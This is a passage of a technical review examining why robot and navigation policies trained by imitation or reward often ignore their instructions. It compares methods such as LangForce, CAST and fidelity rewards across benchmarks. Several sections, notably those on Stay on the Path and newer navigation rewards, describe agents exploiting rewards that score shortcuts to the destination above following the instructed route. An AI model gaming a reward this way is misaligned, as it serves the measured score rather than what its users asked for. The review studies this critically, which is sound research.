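*LangForce* makes a similar comparison during training. Alongside the ordinary policy, it trains a second branch that sees only the scene and learns p(a | o), the actions that are likely whatever the instruction. It then adds a term to the training objective that grows with

log [ π(a | o, l) / p(a | o) ] = log p(l | a, o) − log p(l | o)

The left-hand side measures how much more probable the instruction makes the action. The right-hand side measures the same quantity by how much easier the instruction is to guess after seeing the action, which the method estimates with the language model inside the VLA. A policy that ignores its instructions scores 0. In the 95/5 example, a policy that always lifts the named object scores about 0.05 when asked for the mug and 3.0 when asked for the bowl, the rarer request. The average is again 0.199,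 which is how much reading the instruction lowers the cloning loss. *LangForce* therefore gives extra weight to a benefit that the cloning loss already includes.

The method raised success from 55.2% to 66.5% on SimplerEnv and from 47.8% to 52.6% on the RoboCasa tasks. On a real arm, it raised successes with blocks in an unfamiliar colour from 2 in 30 to 9 in 30. But only part of the gain comes from the comparison itself. The same two branches without the extra term already reached 61.3% on SimplerEnv.

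Other groups' tests of *LangForce* are less encouraging. Xu and colleagues tested it on LIBERO-PRO. When the instruction named a different object, *LangForce* averaged 21% across the four suites and π0.5 under 1%. When the objects were moved and the instruction stayed the same, *LangForce* averaged about 7% and π0.5 about 21%. Xu and colleagues suggest that the *LangForce* policy relied so heavily on the words that it made too little use of the visual cues it needed to adapt to a new layout. In Guo and colleagues' ambiguous scenes, *LangForce* scored 18.6% for intent on recombined instructions, while a similar policy without it scored 31.1%.

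Xu and colleagues' remedy is to change the order of training. They first deliberately train the action-generating part of the network on images and movements alone, so that it learns what the scene predicts. They then add the instructions and train the whole network. The benefit of reading the instructions is still at most ε in this second stage, but the network has already learned much of what it can from the images, so further improvement depends more on the words.

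In a simulated pick-and-place test with random layouts, this training order raised success from 88% to 98% on familiar objects and from 56% to 84% on unfamiliar ones, compared with training everything together. On LIBERO-PRO, the resulting policy avoided *LangForce*'s trade-off but still failed most of the time, averaging about 27% success on moved objects and 28% on newly named ones.

### Adding alternatives to the recordings

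Another approach is to make the scene less informative about the task. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this without new recordings. It finds points in an existing recording where the robot could have done something else, such as a junction where it turned right towards a hallway. A vision-and-language model proposes another instruction for that point, such as "go to the door on the left", and a simple command, such as "turn left". A small policy that has learned only these simple commands produces the matching movement, and CAST attaches it to the recording as an alternative ending.

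The training data then contains several instructions for the same view, each with a different action. This raises H(l | o), which must be small for the shortcut to add little training error. The simple commands are easier to learn than full instructions because they describe the movement itself, so the agent can't infer them from the scene.

For navigation, Glossop and colleagues trained one policy with 86,000 of these alternative movements and an otherwise identical one without them. They tested both on a wheeled robot with 27 instructions in an office hallway, a kitchen and a park. The policy trained with the alternatives did 27% better. The policy trained without them tended to move generically, which was enough for instructions like "move between the rows of chairs", where avoiding collisions is nearly the same as following the instruction.

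With a robot arm, the alternatives doubled the success rate when the scene contained distracting objects, but made little difference when it didn't. This suggests that they did more than make the robot more skilful, since greater skill should have helped in both cases. The method worked even though human judges rated only about 70% of the alternative instructions as correct, and about 60% of the descriptions of the robot's original actions.

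Real demonstrations of the neglected tasks also help, sometimes even when there are very few. In each real scene, Fang and colleagues gave π0.5 twenty demonstrations of one task and zero, one or two of the alternatives. Across four alternative tasks, it succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts with no demonstrations, 8 with one and 22 with two. Guidance raised these totals to 8, 20 and 30. Some of the improvement may be in skill, since the extra demonstrations also show how to perform the movement.

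Hou and Zhao had more trouble. Training π0.5 on 56 demonstrations of a single new task raised its success on that task from 3.75% to 90%, which they attribute to memorisation. With five new tasks in familiar scenes, success rose from 0% to 28%, but only to 4% when they mixed in LIBERO's 40 original tasks. Most of the original tasks can be done without reading the instruction, so adding them lowers the average benefit of reading it.

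But dilution can't explain everything. When Hou and Zhao trained on 16 new tasks and left out the original ones, success on the new tasks fell from 26.2% to 6.2%. They ran only five trials per task in that experiment. They also fine-tuned on a single graphics card, so a larger training run might do better.

### Is imitation at fault, or the data?

Much of the evidence suggests that agents can ignore instructions because of their training data. Policies trained with the same cloning method depended on their instructions in LIBERO's Goal suite but hardly needed them in the other three suites. *CAST* improved instruction following by changing the training examples while keeping the same objective. Lian and colleagues proposed a new objective, but they still call collecting ambiguous scenes the "long-term and fundamental solution".

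But two policies trained on the same recordings can behave very differently. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several VLAs on two tasks, each filmed from a different camera position. At test time they swapped the positions, so that the viewpoint suggested one task and the instruction named the other. SmolVLA, a small model, never followed the viewpoint. A version of it built on a different vision-and-language model, PaliGemma, often did. Neither the size of the underlying model nor its general ability predicted whether a policy would follow the viewpoint.

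In the models Gerigk and colleagues examined more closely, images pulled the planned action towards the wrong task in the early layers of the network, and the models differed in how well the instruction corrected this in later layers. To make models rely more on the instruction, they added a classifier during training that tried to identify the task from the image features, and adjusted the image-processing part of the network to make the classifier fail. This kept the image features changing, so the instruction became a more stable signal of the task. They report that this often eliminated the shortcut of inferring the task from the image.

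It is therefore more accurate to say that cloning permits the shortcut than that it causes it. Cloning trains a policy to use the instruction only as far as it helps predict the recorded actions, and in many robot datasets it helps very little. A reward-trained agent that almost always gets the same request in a given scene has similarly skewed training data. These studies don't settle whether reward training would do better. Xu and colleagues compared their policy with RIPT-VLA, which was fine-tuned with rewards for success and matched their policy's 77.6% success rate on reworded instructions. But that test never changed the requested task, and the two policies differ in more than their training signal.

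More ambiguous data also has limits. It forces a policy to tell its training instructions apart, but the policy can do that without learning what they mean. In Guo and colleagues' scenes for spatial relations, π0.5's nearly perfect intent score fell to 16.0% with empty instructions, so it had clearly learned to depend on them. Yet moving the objects also cut the nearly perfect score by more than half.

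### When harmless rewording matters too much

A policy that uses sentences as labels for tasks may also fail when someone words a familiar request differently. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) searched for small wording changes that kept the meaning but changed the outcome. π0.5 turned on a stove in 100% of simulated trials when told to "switch on the stove" and in 2% when told to "switch on the hot plate". "Fire up the stove" also worked every time, but "turn on the stove" worked in only 6% of trials. For π0, writing "pepsi" instead of "Pepsi" raised success by 44 percentage points.

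Watts and Cui tested 426 pairs of phrases on π0.5 and didn't correct for the number of comparisons, so they expect about 21 differences to look significant by chance. But chance can't plausibly produce a gap as large as 2% versus 100% over 50 trials per phrase. They also discarded cases where the worse-performing phrase might have referred to more than one object in the scene.

These results seem to contradict the finding in *LIBERO-PRO* that a robot carried on as usual when its instruction was a meaningless string. Both can be true if the policy treats each instruction as a code for a task. When the scene makes the task clear, the policy doesn't need the code, so nonsense does no harm. If several tasks are possible, it does need the code, and an unfamiliar wording may match none or the wrong one. Cloning requires the policy to distinguish the sentences in its training data, but nothing in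 the loss trains it to recognize that "hot plate" and "stove" can mean the same thing.

The sensitivity was concentrated in tasks from the fine-tuning data, where 44% of phrase pairs produced a significant difference of at least 18 points, compared with 5% for other tasks. Deliberately convoluted wording cut π0.5's success rate from 97% to 47% on the fine-tuned tasks. On the others, its success rate was around 50% with standard, natural or convoluted wording. Watts and Cui suggest that the policy uses language only where it learned to during training, but they leave the cause open.

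The usual remedy is to train on several wordings of each instruction, but the π0 model that Watts and Cui tested had already been trained this way, and its success still differed by up to 61 points between phrasings. With standard instructions, its success was 21 points lower on tasks that named unfamiliar objects than on tasks that named familiar ones, but the gap was only 3 points with the best phrasing they could find for each task. Some apparent failures to handle new objects may therefore be failures to recognise a phrase.

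Their remedy rewrites the request and leaves the policy unchanged. A language model analyzed thousands of scored phrasings and wrote 10 to 20 rules, such as never replacing "plate" with "dish". Before the robot moves, another model rewrites the user's sentence to fit these rules. π0's success rate started at about 25% on twelve tasks that were not used to write the rules, and the rewriting raised it by 16% to 27% in relative terms. π0.5's success rate rose from 93.6% to 97.8% on fine-tuned tasks but showed no measurable gain on the other tasks, where the wording had already made little difference.

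## What human demonstrations teach about meaning

The argument for imitation is that a demonstration contains parts of a request that the speaker never said. Someone who asks for a mug of coffee rarely adds that it should stay upright, that nothing should get broken on the way, or that the job ends when the mug arrives. The argument has three premises:

1. People act on what a speaker meant, including what the speaker left unsaid.
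2. Recordings of their actions show those unsaid parts.
3. A policy that matches the recorded actions inherits them.

The first premise helps only if the demonstrators were people who knew the request before they acted. ALFRED's demonstrations came from a planner, and human demonstrators often didn't know the request beforehand. *Interactive Language* (Lynch, Wahid and colleagues, 2022) lists eight datasets of human-guided behaviour with language labels, and in five of them people added the language afterwards. Of the other three, only DeepMind's has more than about 500 different instructions.

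The second premise fails if the recordings never include a situation where the unsaid part matters. If every mug is empty, a careful person and a careless one look the same on camera. When the recordings do include such situations, a demonstration can settle questions that are awkward to answer in a program. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) faced such questions when they wrote automatic tests for their agent in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*. To score "lift", they had to decide how high was high enough, and whether the answer should be different for a table. Correcting the scoring rule for counting tasks could change the score by up to 30%.

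The third premise is about what training extracts from the recordings, and DeepMind's playroom experiments are an early large test of it.

### DeepMind's playroom agents

In the playroom recordings of *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, one person (the setter) made a request based on a prompt such as "Ask the other player to lift something in the room". Another person (the solver) read the request and then tried to carry it out. Raters judged more than 90% of these episodes successful.

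The recordings are less informative about when to stop. The setter ended the episode with a key press once the solver had succeeded or clearly failed, so the solver never had to decide that the job was finished. The ratings didn't test stopping either. Raters marked the first moment of success, which was enough for the episode to count, so an agent that put a toy on the bed and then took it off could still be rated successful.

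DeepMind's group used different methods to train several agents on the same recordings. Raters then judged how well each agent carried out requests that people had typed in other episodes.

| Training | Episodes judged successful |
|---|---|
| Cloning, without access to the request | under 5% |
| Cloning | 20.1% |
| Cloning and auxiliary objectives | 37.3% |
| The same, with a learned reward | 46.8% |
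| The same, with practice on replayed human requests | 57.0% |
| Human solvers | over 90% |

The auxiliary objectives trained the network to predict whether an image and a request came from the same episode, and to recognise the coloured objects in view. The learned reward came from a second network, trained to distinguish human episodes from the agent's. The agent received a high reward when this network classified its behaviour as human. This is reward training, but the reward is derived from the demonstrations.

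Cloning alone therefore missed much of what the recordings could teach. In a simpler experiment that suggests what it missed, the group recorded 40,498 successful episodes of people putting a named object on a bed. The agent trained only by cloning learned to put objects on the bed but seemed to choose them at random. Adding either the auxiliary objectives or the learned reward helped it choose the right object.

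Matching people's actions more closely also didn't make agents better at following requests. The agents with the learned reward predicted people's actions in held-out episodes less accurately than the others, but they succeeded more often. The third premise is therefore too loose, because only a few movements depend on the request, and they have little effect on how closely an agent matches people overall.

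One experiment suggests that the agents learned what individual words mean. The group removed about 23,000 training episodes, every one with an orange duck in the room, but kept those with other ducks and other orange objects. An agent trained on the rest could lift an orange duck on request almost as well as one trained on everything. An agent that treated each sentence as a single code for a task would have no obvious way to do this.

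The 2021 successor, MIA, used no reward and none of the simulator's hidden information. Abramson and colleagues trained it by cloning and by matching images to language, on 275,676 five-minute episodes averaging about four requests each. Since the solver had to finish one request and wait for the next, these recordings should contain more evidence about when to stop. People who gave MIA requests live judged it successful over 70% of the time, about three quarters of the rate for human solvers. Removing the image–language matching lowered its success. Even when both agents learned from the older recordings, MIA beat the earlier cloned agent by 20% on average in automatic tests, so more data can't explain all of the improvement.

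MIA learned to do some things that nobody had programmed, such as asking clarifying questions, although Abramson and colleagues don't say how often it asked them or how good they were. At first it could not "clear" a table, because the verb was missing from its training data. After about an hour of demonstrations, its performance on this task was close to its peak. Demonstrations can evidently teach the meaning of a new word quickly, at least to an agent that already knows how to move objects.

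### Copying the slips

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* acknowledges that imitation alone doesn't separate human skill from human error, and lists clumsiness and lapses of attention among the things its agents could copy. In *Don't Copy the Teacher*, Min, Zhu and colleagues (2022) make this a general objection, arguing that cloning reproduces people's low-level mistakes without their intentions.

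Their evidence comes from TEACh, a dataset of household tasks in simulated homes. One person, the commander, explains a task by chat, and another, the driver, carries it out. The driver can ask about whatever the commander left out. One driver, told to prepare coffee in a clean mug, asks how many are needed. TEACh therefore meets the conditions for the first premise, and the chats also state some of what the instructions leave out.

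But the drivers also did a lot that served no visible purpose. In 26.8% of the training demonstrations, they undid an action straight away, usually by putting an object down and picking it up again. In 14.1%, they handled an object unrelated to the task. Some of this may have been exploration, but Min and colleagues doubt that exploration explains the extreme cases.

They then examined the Episodic Transformer, a model cloned from these demonstrations, and two modular models that plan at a more abstract level, Symbiote and FILM. The cloned model made these self-cancelling moves in 46.2% of tasks in familiar rooms and 48.1% in new ones. Symbiote made them in 5.1% and 2.8%, and FILM never did. The cloned model also often got stuck, repeating the same pointless action ten times or more.

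The figures support the claim that the model copies people, but copying can't fully explain its behavior, because it cancelled its own actions more often than people did. One plausible reason is that a slip puts the model in a situation where the recordings make the same slip likely again. A person who puts a knife down and picks it up again may have been thinking about where to cut. The model learns the two movements but not the thinking that would end them, so it may keep repeating them.

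The comparison with the other two models is harder to interpret because they differ from the cloned model in design as well as training, and FILM's movements come from a fixed procedure that may not produce this kind of loop. Symbiote handled unrelated objects more often than the cloned model did (in 30.6% of tasks in new rooms, against 20.3%). When the driver needed the commander's answer to find an object in a closed cupboard or drawer, none of the three models completed a task by using it. Min and colleagues conclude that researchers should avoid imitation learning for such tasks. Their results are good evidence against cloning from unfiltered recordings, but they don't show which method would recover what people meant.

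Some of the scoring also rewarded copying mistakes. In one of TEACh's two tests, an agent had to reproduce the changes that the driver had made to the room. If the driver happened to leave the coffee machine off, an agent that made the coffee and left the machine on could fail.

### Labelling after the fact

Researchers can rewrite the instructions attached to the slips instead of filtering the slips out. In *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, Lynch and Sermanet (2020) had people steer a simulated robot arm around a tabletop without an assigned task. Other people then watched clips a second or two long and wrote the instruction that would get the robot from the first frame to the last.

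Lynch and colleagues did this with real robots and on a much larger scale. Operators worked in sessions of about ten minutes and were given optional prompts, such as making a square out of blocks. They sometimes worked towards the wrong shape or knocked blocks off the table, and the team kept these mistakes in the data. Annotators then picked out 24 behaviours from each video, marked where each began and ended, and wrote a command describing it. A policy cloned from 299,000 of these examples followed short instructions with an estimated success rate of 93.5%.

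With this method, even an operator's mistakes become useful examples. If someone aiming for a square knocks a block off the table, the clip becomes a good example of "push the block off the table". The method also helps keep the agent from ignoring the words of an instruction, because one session yields many different instructions for similar views of the same table.

But the words now mean something different to the agent. Bayes' rule, which also underlies *LangForce*, shows how:

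p(a | o, l) = p(a | o) · p(l | o, a) / p(l | o)

Behavioral cloning estimates p(a | o, l), the probability of action a given observation o and instruction l. When the demonstrator hears the instruction first, this describes how a person responds to it. When an annotator adds the label later, nobody has acted on the instruction. The estimate is then proportional to p(a | o), how often operators took that action in that scene, times p(l | o, a), how likely an annotator was to describe the action in those words. The agent therefore learns "pick up the mug" as the kind of movement that people describe as picking up the mug.

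Suppose the mug is full of coffee, and operators who are just moving things around tilt it in 4 lifts out of 10. If annotators label every lift "pick up the mug", a policy that matches the data will spill the coffee in 40% of its attempts. If they label half of the tilted lifts "pour out the coffee" instead, 8 lifts are still labeled "pick up the mug" and 2 of those are tilted, so the spill rate falls to 25%. An operator asked to pick up the mug would presumably have kept it level. The policy can learn that care from these recordings only if operators happened to show it or annotators mentioned it. Annotators are also unlikely to write "don't touch the bowl" about a clip in which nobody touches it.

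The choice of clips also affects the language. In an earlier method, annotators described clips cut at random, and 47% of their instructions directed the robot to an object or place. When Lynch and colleagues let annotators choose the clips, the figure was 83%, close to the 84% for commands that people gave the finished robot. The labels therefore resembled real requests in form, but this doesn't show that people would have carried out those requests in the same way.

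Lynch and Sermanet found that undirected play was better training material than demonstrations of set tasks. With equal amounts of data, the policy trained on play succeeded 47.1% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the policy trained on demonstrations. In both cases annotators wrote the instructions after the movements were recorded, so the difference reflects the variety of the movements. The test instructions also came from people watching finished tasks, so success on them shows that the robot can reproduce a described task, which is a narrower ability than working out what a speaker wants.

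Relabelling can be used in reward training as well as imitation. When an agent does the wrong thing, the method in *Grounding Hindsight Instructions in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2022) replaces the instruction with one that fits what happened and treats the attempt as a success.

### Instructions about how to act

A policy can learn some unstated parts of a request from demonstrations. If people always keep a full mug level, the policy can learn to do the same whenever a full mug is in view. This reliance on visual cues can also lead it to neglect the instruction. Speakers need to specify how to do a task when that depends on what they want at the time, such as whether to hold the mug by the handle or the rim.

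*Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* tests whether robot policies can use such words. The researchers collected 684 failed attempts by five VLAs in a simulator. For each failure, a vision-and-language model watched the video and wrote a correction, such as moving the gripper further right before closing it. The researchers checked 50 corrections from across the study and found that 44 identified the real cause. They then reran each failed attempt from the same starting point under several conditions:

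| Change to the attempt | Failures that became successes |
|---|---|
| New random seed only | 20.9% |
| Correction added | 10.2% |
| Opposite of the correction added | 8.2% |
| Neutral sentence added | 19.7% |

Good advice was only slightly better than opposite advice, and both were worse than trying again. A neutral sentence asking the robot to follow the task instruction did little harm, so the extra length can't explain the drop. Using a new random seed along with the correction raised the rate only to 10.8%. The policies therefore reacted to the content of the advice, but generally not in a way that helped.

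The researchers suspected the training data, in which the instruction usually stays the same while the arm approaches, grasps and lifts. They kept the demonstrations but added 272,662 sentences describing the movement in each part of an episode. For comparison, they trained the same five models on the original instructions alone.

To see whether the new sentences had any effect, they compared the arm's path under each correction with its path under the opposite correction. The models trained on the added sentences moved in the requested direction in 84.4% of cases, and the comparison models did so in 52.7%. Chance is about 50%. The demonstrations already contained these movements, but the policies learned to connect them with words only when the text described them. This is strong evidence that the labels, as well as the actions, limit what a cloned policy can learn about meaning.

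The improvement was limited. With corrections, the retrained models recovered 12.1% of their failures, up from 5.9% for the comparison models, but they recovered 14.4% by trying again without corrections. The researchers also built three tasks in which only the instruction specifies how the robot should act. In one, an invisible barrier blocks one side of a carrot, and the instruction specifies which side is open. The retrained models put the carrot on the plate in 20.8% of attempts, but passed over the barrier every time. When the instruction named the end of the carrot to grasp or the part of a towel on which to place a spoon, they complied in 35.3% and 44.4% of their successful attempts, respectively, no better than chance.

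The added sentences rarely covered such cases. Over 83% of them mentioned a direction of movement, but only about 0.2% mentioned the near or far part of an object, and fewer still identified a part by its colour. The study also covers only one simulated robot and short tasks, and it doesn't separate the effect of describing manner from that of changing the instruction during an episode.

A language model wrote the added sentences, with instructions not to mention spilling, breaking or gentleness unless the source annotations did, and not to describe stopping or holding still. These rules kept the text close to the recorded movements, but they also meant that the policies were trained on almost no language about taking care or knowing when to stop.

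## How the reward decides which words matter

A reward depends on the instruction only in the ways its designer chose. Suppose a robot earns 1 for holding the mug in the air and 0 for anything else, whether the request is "pick up the mug" or "pick up the mug by the handle". Every movement earns the same score under both requests. A robot that always grabs the rim can earn the maximum, so more practice with this reward won't teach it what "by the handle" means.

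More generally, if

R(τ, l₁) = R(τ, l₂) for every possible behaviour τ in a scene,

then nothing in the reward favours a policy that tells l₁ and l₂ apart. Nothing penalises such a policy either, so a robot that learned about handles from demonstrations may keep the habit through reward training or lose it.

A constant difference between the two rewards doesn't help. Many current systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores several attempts at the same instruction and compares each score with the group's average. Adding half a point to the score of every attempt at l₂ also raises the average by half a point, so the comparison stays the same.

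This insensitivity is useful when two sentences mean the same thing. A reward for a lit stove is the same for "switch on the stove" and "switch on the hot plate", the wordings that Watts and Cui's robot treated so differently. A robot trained on both loses reward if it fails on either.

### Skewed requests

Suppose that 95% of requests are for the mug and 5% are for the bowl, and the robot gets a reward of 1 for lifting the named object. A robot that always lifts the mug gets an average reward of 0.95. Reward training is therefore exposed to the same skew in the data as cloning.

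The reward can make the skew worse. A policy that ignores the words but copies the proportions in the data, lifting the mug 95% of the time, earns an average reward of 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, while one that always lifts the mug earns 0.95. Unless the policy starts to use the words, reward training pushes it to stop lifting the bowl.

It is then hard to recover. Let q be the probability that the robot lifts the bowl when asked for it, and let z be the network's internal score for that choice, with q = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For each request for the bowl, the average push towards lifting it is

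cloning: d(log q)/dz = 1 − q

reward: dq/dz = q(1 − q)

At q = 0.01, the push is 0.99 under cloning and 0.0099 under the reward, a hundred times weaker. A reward-trained robot has to find the right action by chance, while a recording shows it every time. If GRPO makes eight attempts at each request, about 92% of the groups will contain no bowl, so all eight attempts will score 0 and the robot will learn nothing from them. *JOP-VLN* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) deals with this problem in navigation by applying GRPO only to the fifth of its samples in which the model was least certain what to do.

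One advantage of reward training is that the designer can ask for the bowl as often as the mug without recording new demonstrations, which cuts the average reward for always lifting the mug from 0.95 to 0.5. This helps only if the robot occasionally lifts the bowl.

### Rewarding the task, whatever the wording

*Prompt Driven Exploration* (Jiang, Marangola and colleagues, 2026) builds a training method on the fact that a reward need not depend on wording. The reward is 1 if the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise, whatever sentence the robot received. If the task is to open a drawer, the robot gets 1 for opening it whether the sentence was "open the drawer" or "pull the handle toward you". It also gets 1 if it receives the second sentence but opens the drawer by hooking the top edge.

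The method helps robots that rarely or never succeed with the normal wording. In one example, a robot running π0.5 was told to "close the microwave", but it picked up a mug, moved it towards the microwave and stalled. This resembled a task from its training, in which it had to put a mug in the microwave and then close the door. A vision-and-language model examined the failed attempts and suggested other sentences. With "push on the microwave door until it shuts", the robot closed the door without further training. Reward training then made the successful movements more likely under both the new sentence and the original one.

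That last step can correct a misreading, so that "close the microwave" produces the right action instead of a familiar one. It works because the reward distinguishes a closed door from a moved mug. On a real arm, the method tripled the starting policy's average success rate on three tasks in under an hour. Choosing sentences by watching the failures was important. In simulation, random paraphrases helped about as little as random variation in the robot's actions.

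But the robot doesn't have to do what the new sentence says. *Prompt Driven Exploration* notes that even ungrammatical or oddly worded sentences are useful if they lead to success. One that worked was "do not close the cabinet close microwave". The final tests used only the standard wording of each task, so they show that the robots learned the tasks, but not whether the robots follow other sentences more closely than before.

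### *Stay on the Path*

An early navigation study shows what can happen when a reward leaves out most of the instruction. In Room-to-Room (R2R), a widely used dataset, an agent moves between viewpoints photographed inside real buildings and is asked to follow a written description of a route. Every route is the shortest path to its destination, so an agent that heads straight there will seem to follow the description even if it used only the last few words.

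Jain, Magalhaes and colleagues (2019), in *Stay on the Path*, wanted to distinguish following the route from reaching the destination. They had noticed that other researchers' agents improved after training on machine-written instructions, even though the middle parts of those instructions often didn't match the route. This suggested that the usual scores hardly depended on the middle of the route.

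The Room-for-Room (R4R) dataset joins pairs of R2R routes, and their instructions, where one route ends near the start of the other. In the buildings reserved for testing, the joined routes average 20.2 metres, while the shortest path from start to end averages 10.1 metres, so an agent can now reach the destination without following the instructions.

The usual score, success weighted by path length (SPL), doesn't register the difference:

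SPL = S · d / max(len(P), d)

Here S is 1 if the agent stops close enough to the destination and 0 otherwise, d is the shortest distance from start to destination, and len(P) is the length of the agent's path P. The formula does not include the instructed route.

Jain and colleagues proposed coverage weighted by length score (CLS), which compares P with the whole instructed route Q. It multiplies a coverage score, PC, by a length score, LS:

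PC = (1/n) Σ exp(−d(q, P) / D), summed over the n points q of Q

E = PC · len(Q)

LS = E / (E + |E − len(P)|)

CLS = PC · LS

Here d(q, P) is the distance from a point q on the instructed route to the nearest point on the agent's path P, and D is the distance that counts as close enough for success. E is the expected path length for an agent that covered that much of the route, and LS falls if the agent's path is longer or shorter than E.

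Suppose D is 3 metres and the instructions lead around three sides of a square with 3-metre sides and a point at each corner. The agent instead walks along the fourth side, which is the shortest path to the destination, so its SPL is a perfect 1.0. For CLS, the two corners it visits count 1 each, and the two it misses, which are 3 metres from its path, count e⁻¹, or 0.37, each. That gives PC = 0.68, E = 6.2 metres, LS = 0.66 and CLS = 0.45. An agent that follows the instructions gets a CLS of 1.0 but an SPL of only 3/9, or 0.33.

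### Two rewards for the same agent

Jain and colleagues then trained the same kind of navigation agent with two different rewards. The goal reward paid the agent at each step for the distance by which it got closer to the destination, plus 1 at the end for success. Over a whole episode, these payments add up to

d(start, destination) − d(end, destination) + S

The intermediate positions cancel out, so both routes on the square earn 3 + 1 = 4. With a discount factor below 1, the direct route earns more, because the instructed one begins by moving away from the destination. The fidelity reward was zero until the end, when it equaled S + CLS. Under it, the direct route earns 1.45 and the instructed one earns 2.

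The results for unseen buildings include random walks and Speaker-Follower, an earlier agent trained by supervised learning. CLS ranges from 0 to 100. Jain and colleagues shortened the instructions to their last five tokens (words or symbols).

| Agent | CLS | CLS with the last five tokens | CLS with no instruction | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 22.3 | – | – | 13.8% |
| Speaker-Follower | 29.6 | – | – | 23.8% |
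| Goal reward | 20.4 | 20.4 | 17.4 | 28.6% |
| Fidelity reward | 34.6 | 25.3 | 23.0 | 26.1% |

The goal-rewarded agent reached its destination most often but followed the route slightly less well than a random walk. Removing all but the end of the instruction did not change its CLS, but lowered the fidelity-rewarded agent's by about nine points. On R2R, where the instructed path is also the shortest, the two rewards produced similar agents, with CLS of 47.4 and 50.9. The fidelity reward made a clear difference only with data in which the instructed route could differ from the shortest path to the destination.

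Despite the tie at 20.4, the earlier words did help the goal-rewarded agent find the destination, since its success rate fell from 28.6% to 23.4% with the shortened instructions. In buildings it had trained in, its CLS also fell, from 40.4 to 35.1. In the unseen buildings, its paths averaged 32.5 metres, over three times the direct distance, so it wasn't usually taking shortcuts, and its low CLS there probably comes from a lot of wandering.

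The study also can't show whether imitation or reward works better. Both reward-trained agents began with cloning, and Jain and colleagues kept mixing cloning into the reward training in decreasing amounts. Speaker-Follower has a different architecture, and its supervision was also based on the destination. It chose its own moves during training, and the "correct" action at each point was the one that brought it closest to the end. On the square, that label would always send it along the fourth side. Supervised learning can therefore leave out the route, just as a reward can, if the labels are based only on the destination.

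### Later tests of the fidelity reward

CLS doesn't depend on the order in which the agent visits the points on a route. Suppose the instructions lead clockwise around all four sides of the square and back to the start, but the agent goes anticlockwise. It visits every corner and walks the right distance, so its CLS is 1.0. Some R4R routes do return to their starting point.

Ilharco, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping*, proposed a score that respects the order. Dynamic time warping (DTW) matches the points of the two paths without letting either path go backwards, and finds the matching with the smallest total distance. The normalised score is

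nDTW = exp(−DTW(Q, P) / (n · D))

For the anticlockwise walk, the smallest total is 12 metres. The route has five points, counting the start twice, so nDTW = exp(−12/15), or about 0.45. Ilharco and colleagues also asked nine people which of several paths they would prefer a robot to take if they had told it to follow a given path. The nDTW ranking was closer to people's preferences than the CLS ranking in 162 sets of paths, and further from them in 46.

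They then rewarded the agent at each step for any improvement in its nDTW score. On R4R, this agent had a CLS of 35.4 and a goal-rewarded one had 33.4, a gap of only 2 points compared with 14 in the earlier study. In *BabyWalk*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2020) retrained the original type of agent with both original rewards and found a gap of about 3 points, 39.2 against 36.3. Their two agents tied at 31.3 on nDTW.

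Fidelity-rewarded agents scored between 34.6 and 39.2 in all three studies, while goal-rewarded ones ranged from 20.4 to 36.3. The large gap in *Stay on the Path* seems due in large part to an unusually poor goal-rewarded agent. Zhu and colleagues' goal-rewarded agent behaved more like the one in the square example, taking paths that averaged 12.3 metres on routes about 20 metres long.

Zhu and colleagues also trained their own agent, BabyWalk, which allows a more direct comparison between training signals. They cut each long instruction into short steps and trained the agent by imitation on one step at a time, then trained it on longer stretches with the fidelity reward. With imitation alone, the agent's CLS on R4R was 27.9. Adding the reward raised it to 45.5, and gradually lengthening the stretches raised it further, to 49.4.

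The success rate hardly moved, from 24.7% to 25.0% and then 27.3%, so the reward mainly changed how the agent travelled. Its average path shrank from 43.4 metres to 22.8 and then 19.0. CLS penalises extra length, so some of the improvement may come from less wandering rather than closer attention to the words. A test with changed or shortened instructions could distinguish between these explanations. The imitation stage also started every short step from the expert's position, so the imitation-only agent had never practised a whole route.

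An agent can follow routes well without a fidelity reward. *3D Gaussian Map with Open-Set Semantic Grouping for Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) reports a CLS of 60 on R4R for an agent fine-tuned with DAgger, an imitation method. Its pretraining and much richer representation of the building probably account for much of the difference from the 2019 agents, so this result isn't evidence that imitation beats reward.

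### What newer navigation rewards score

Many recent navigation rewards still don't measure whether the agent follows the route in the instruction. *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026) rewards progress towards the goal and adds 2.5 for success. *Trajectory-Diversity-Driven Robust Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) rewards stopping close to the destination and subtracts a penalty for any distance beyond the shortest path. *Nipping the Drift in the Bud* (2026) includes SPL in its reward so that agents find shorter paths.

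In *ETP-R1*, Ye, Mao and colleagues (2025) use a different reward for each dataset. For R2R, the reward is SPL plus a bonus for success, minus a penalty for stopping far from the destination. They also train on Room-across-Room (RxR), whose instructions average 120 words and often describe indirect routes. SPL would reward the agent for taking shortcuts against these instructions, so they replace it with nDTW, nDTW counted only for successful episodes, and a version of SPL based on the length of the instructed route.

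Applied to the three-sided route around the square, these formulas give very different incentives:

| Reward | Direct route | Instructed route |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Li and colleagues | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Ye and colleagues, for R2R | 2.0 | 1.33 |
| Ye and colleagues, for RxR | 2.2 | 3.0 |

Two of the four rewards are higher when the agent disobeys. This does little harm on R2R, where the instructed route is always the shortest one. But an agent trained on either reward has no incentive to learn what "go the long way round" means, and could lose reward by complying if someone used the same formula on other routes. In the last row, the difference comes entirely from nDTW, because the modified version of SPL gives both routes the maximum score and so only removes the penalty for the longer walk.

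When Ye and colleagues applied the RxR reward after imitation training, nDTW in unseen buildings rose from 63.8 to 65.3. The reward stage also used a tenth of the training data that the imitation stage hadn't seen, so the reward may not account for all of that small gain.

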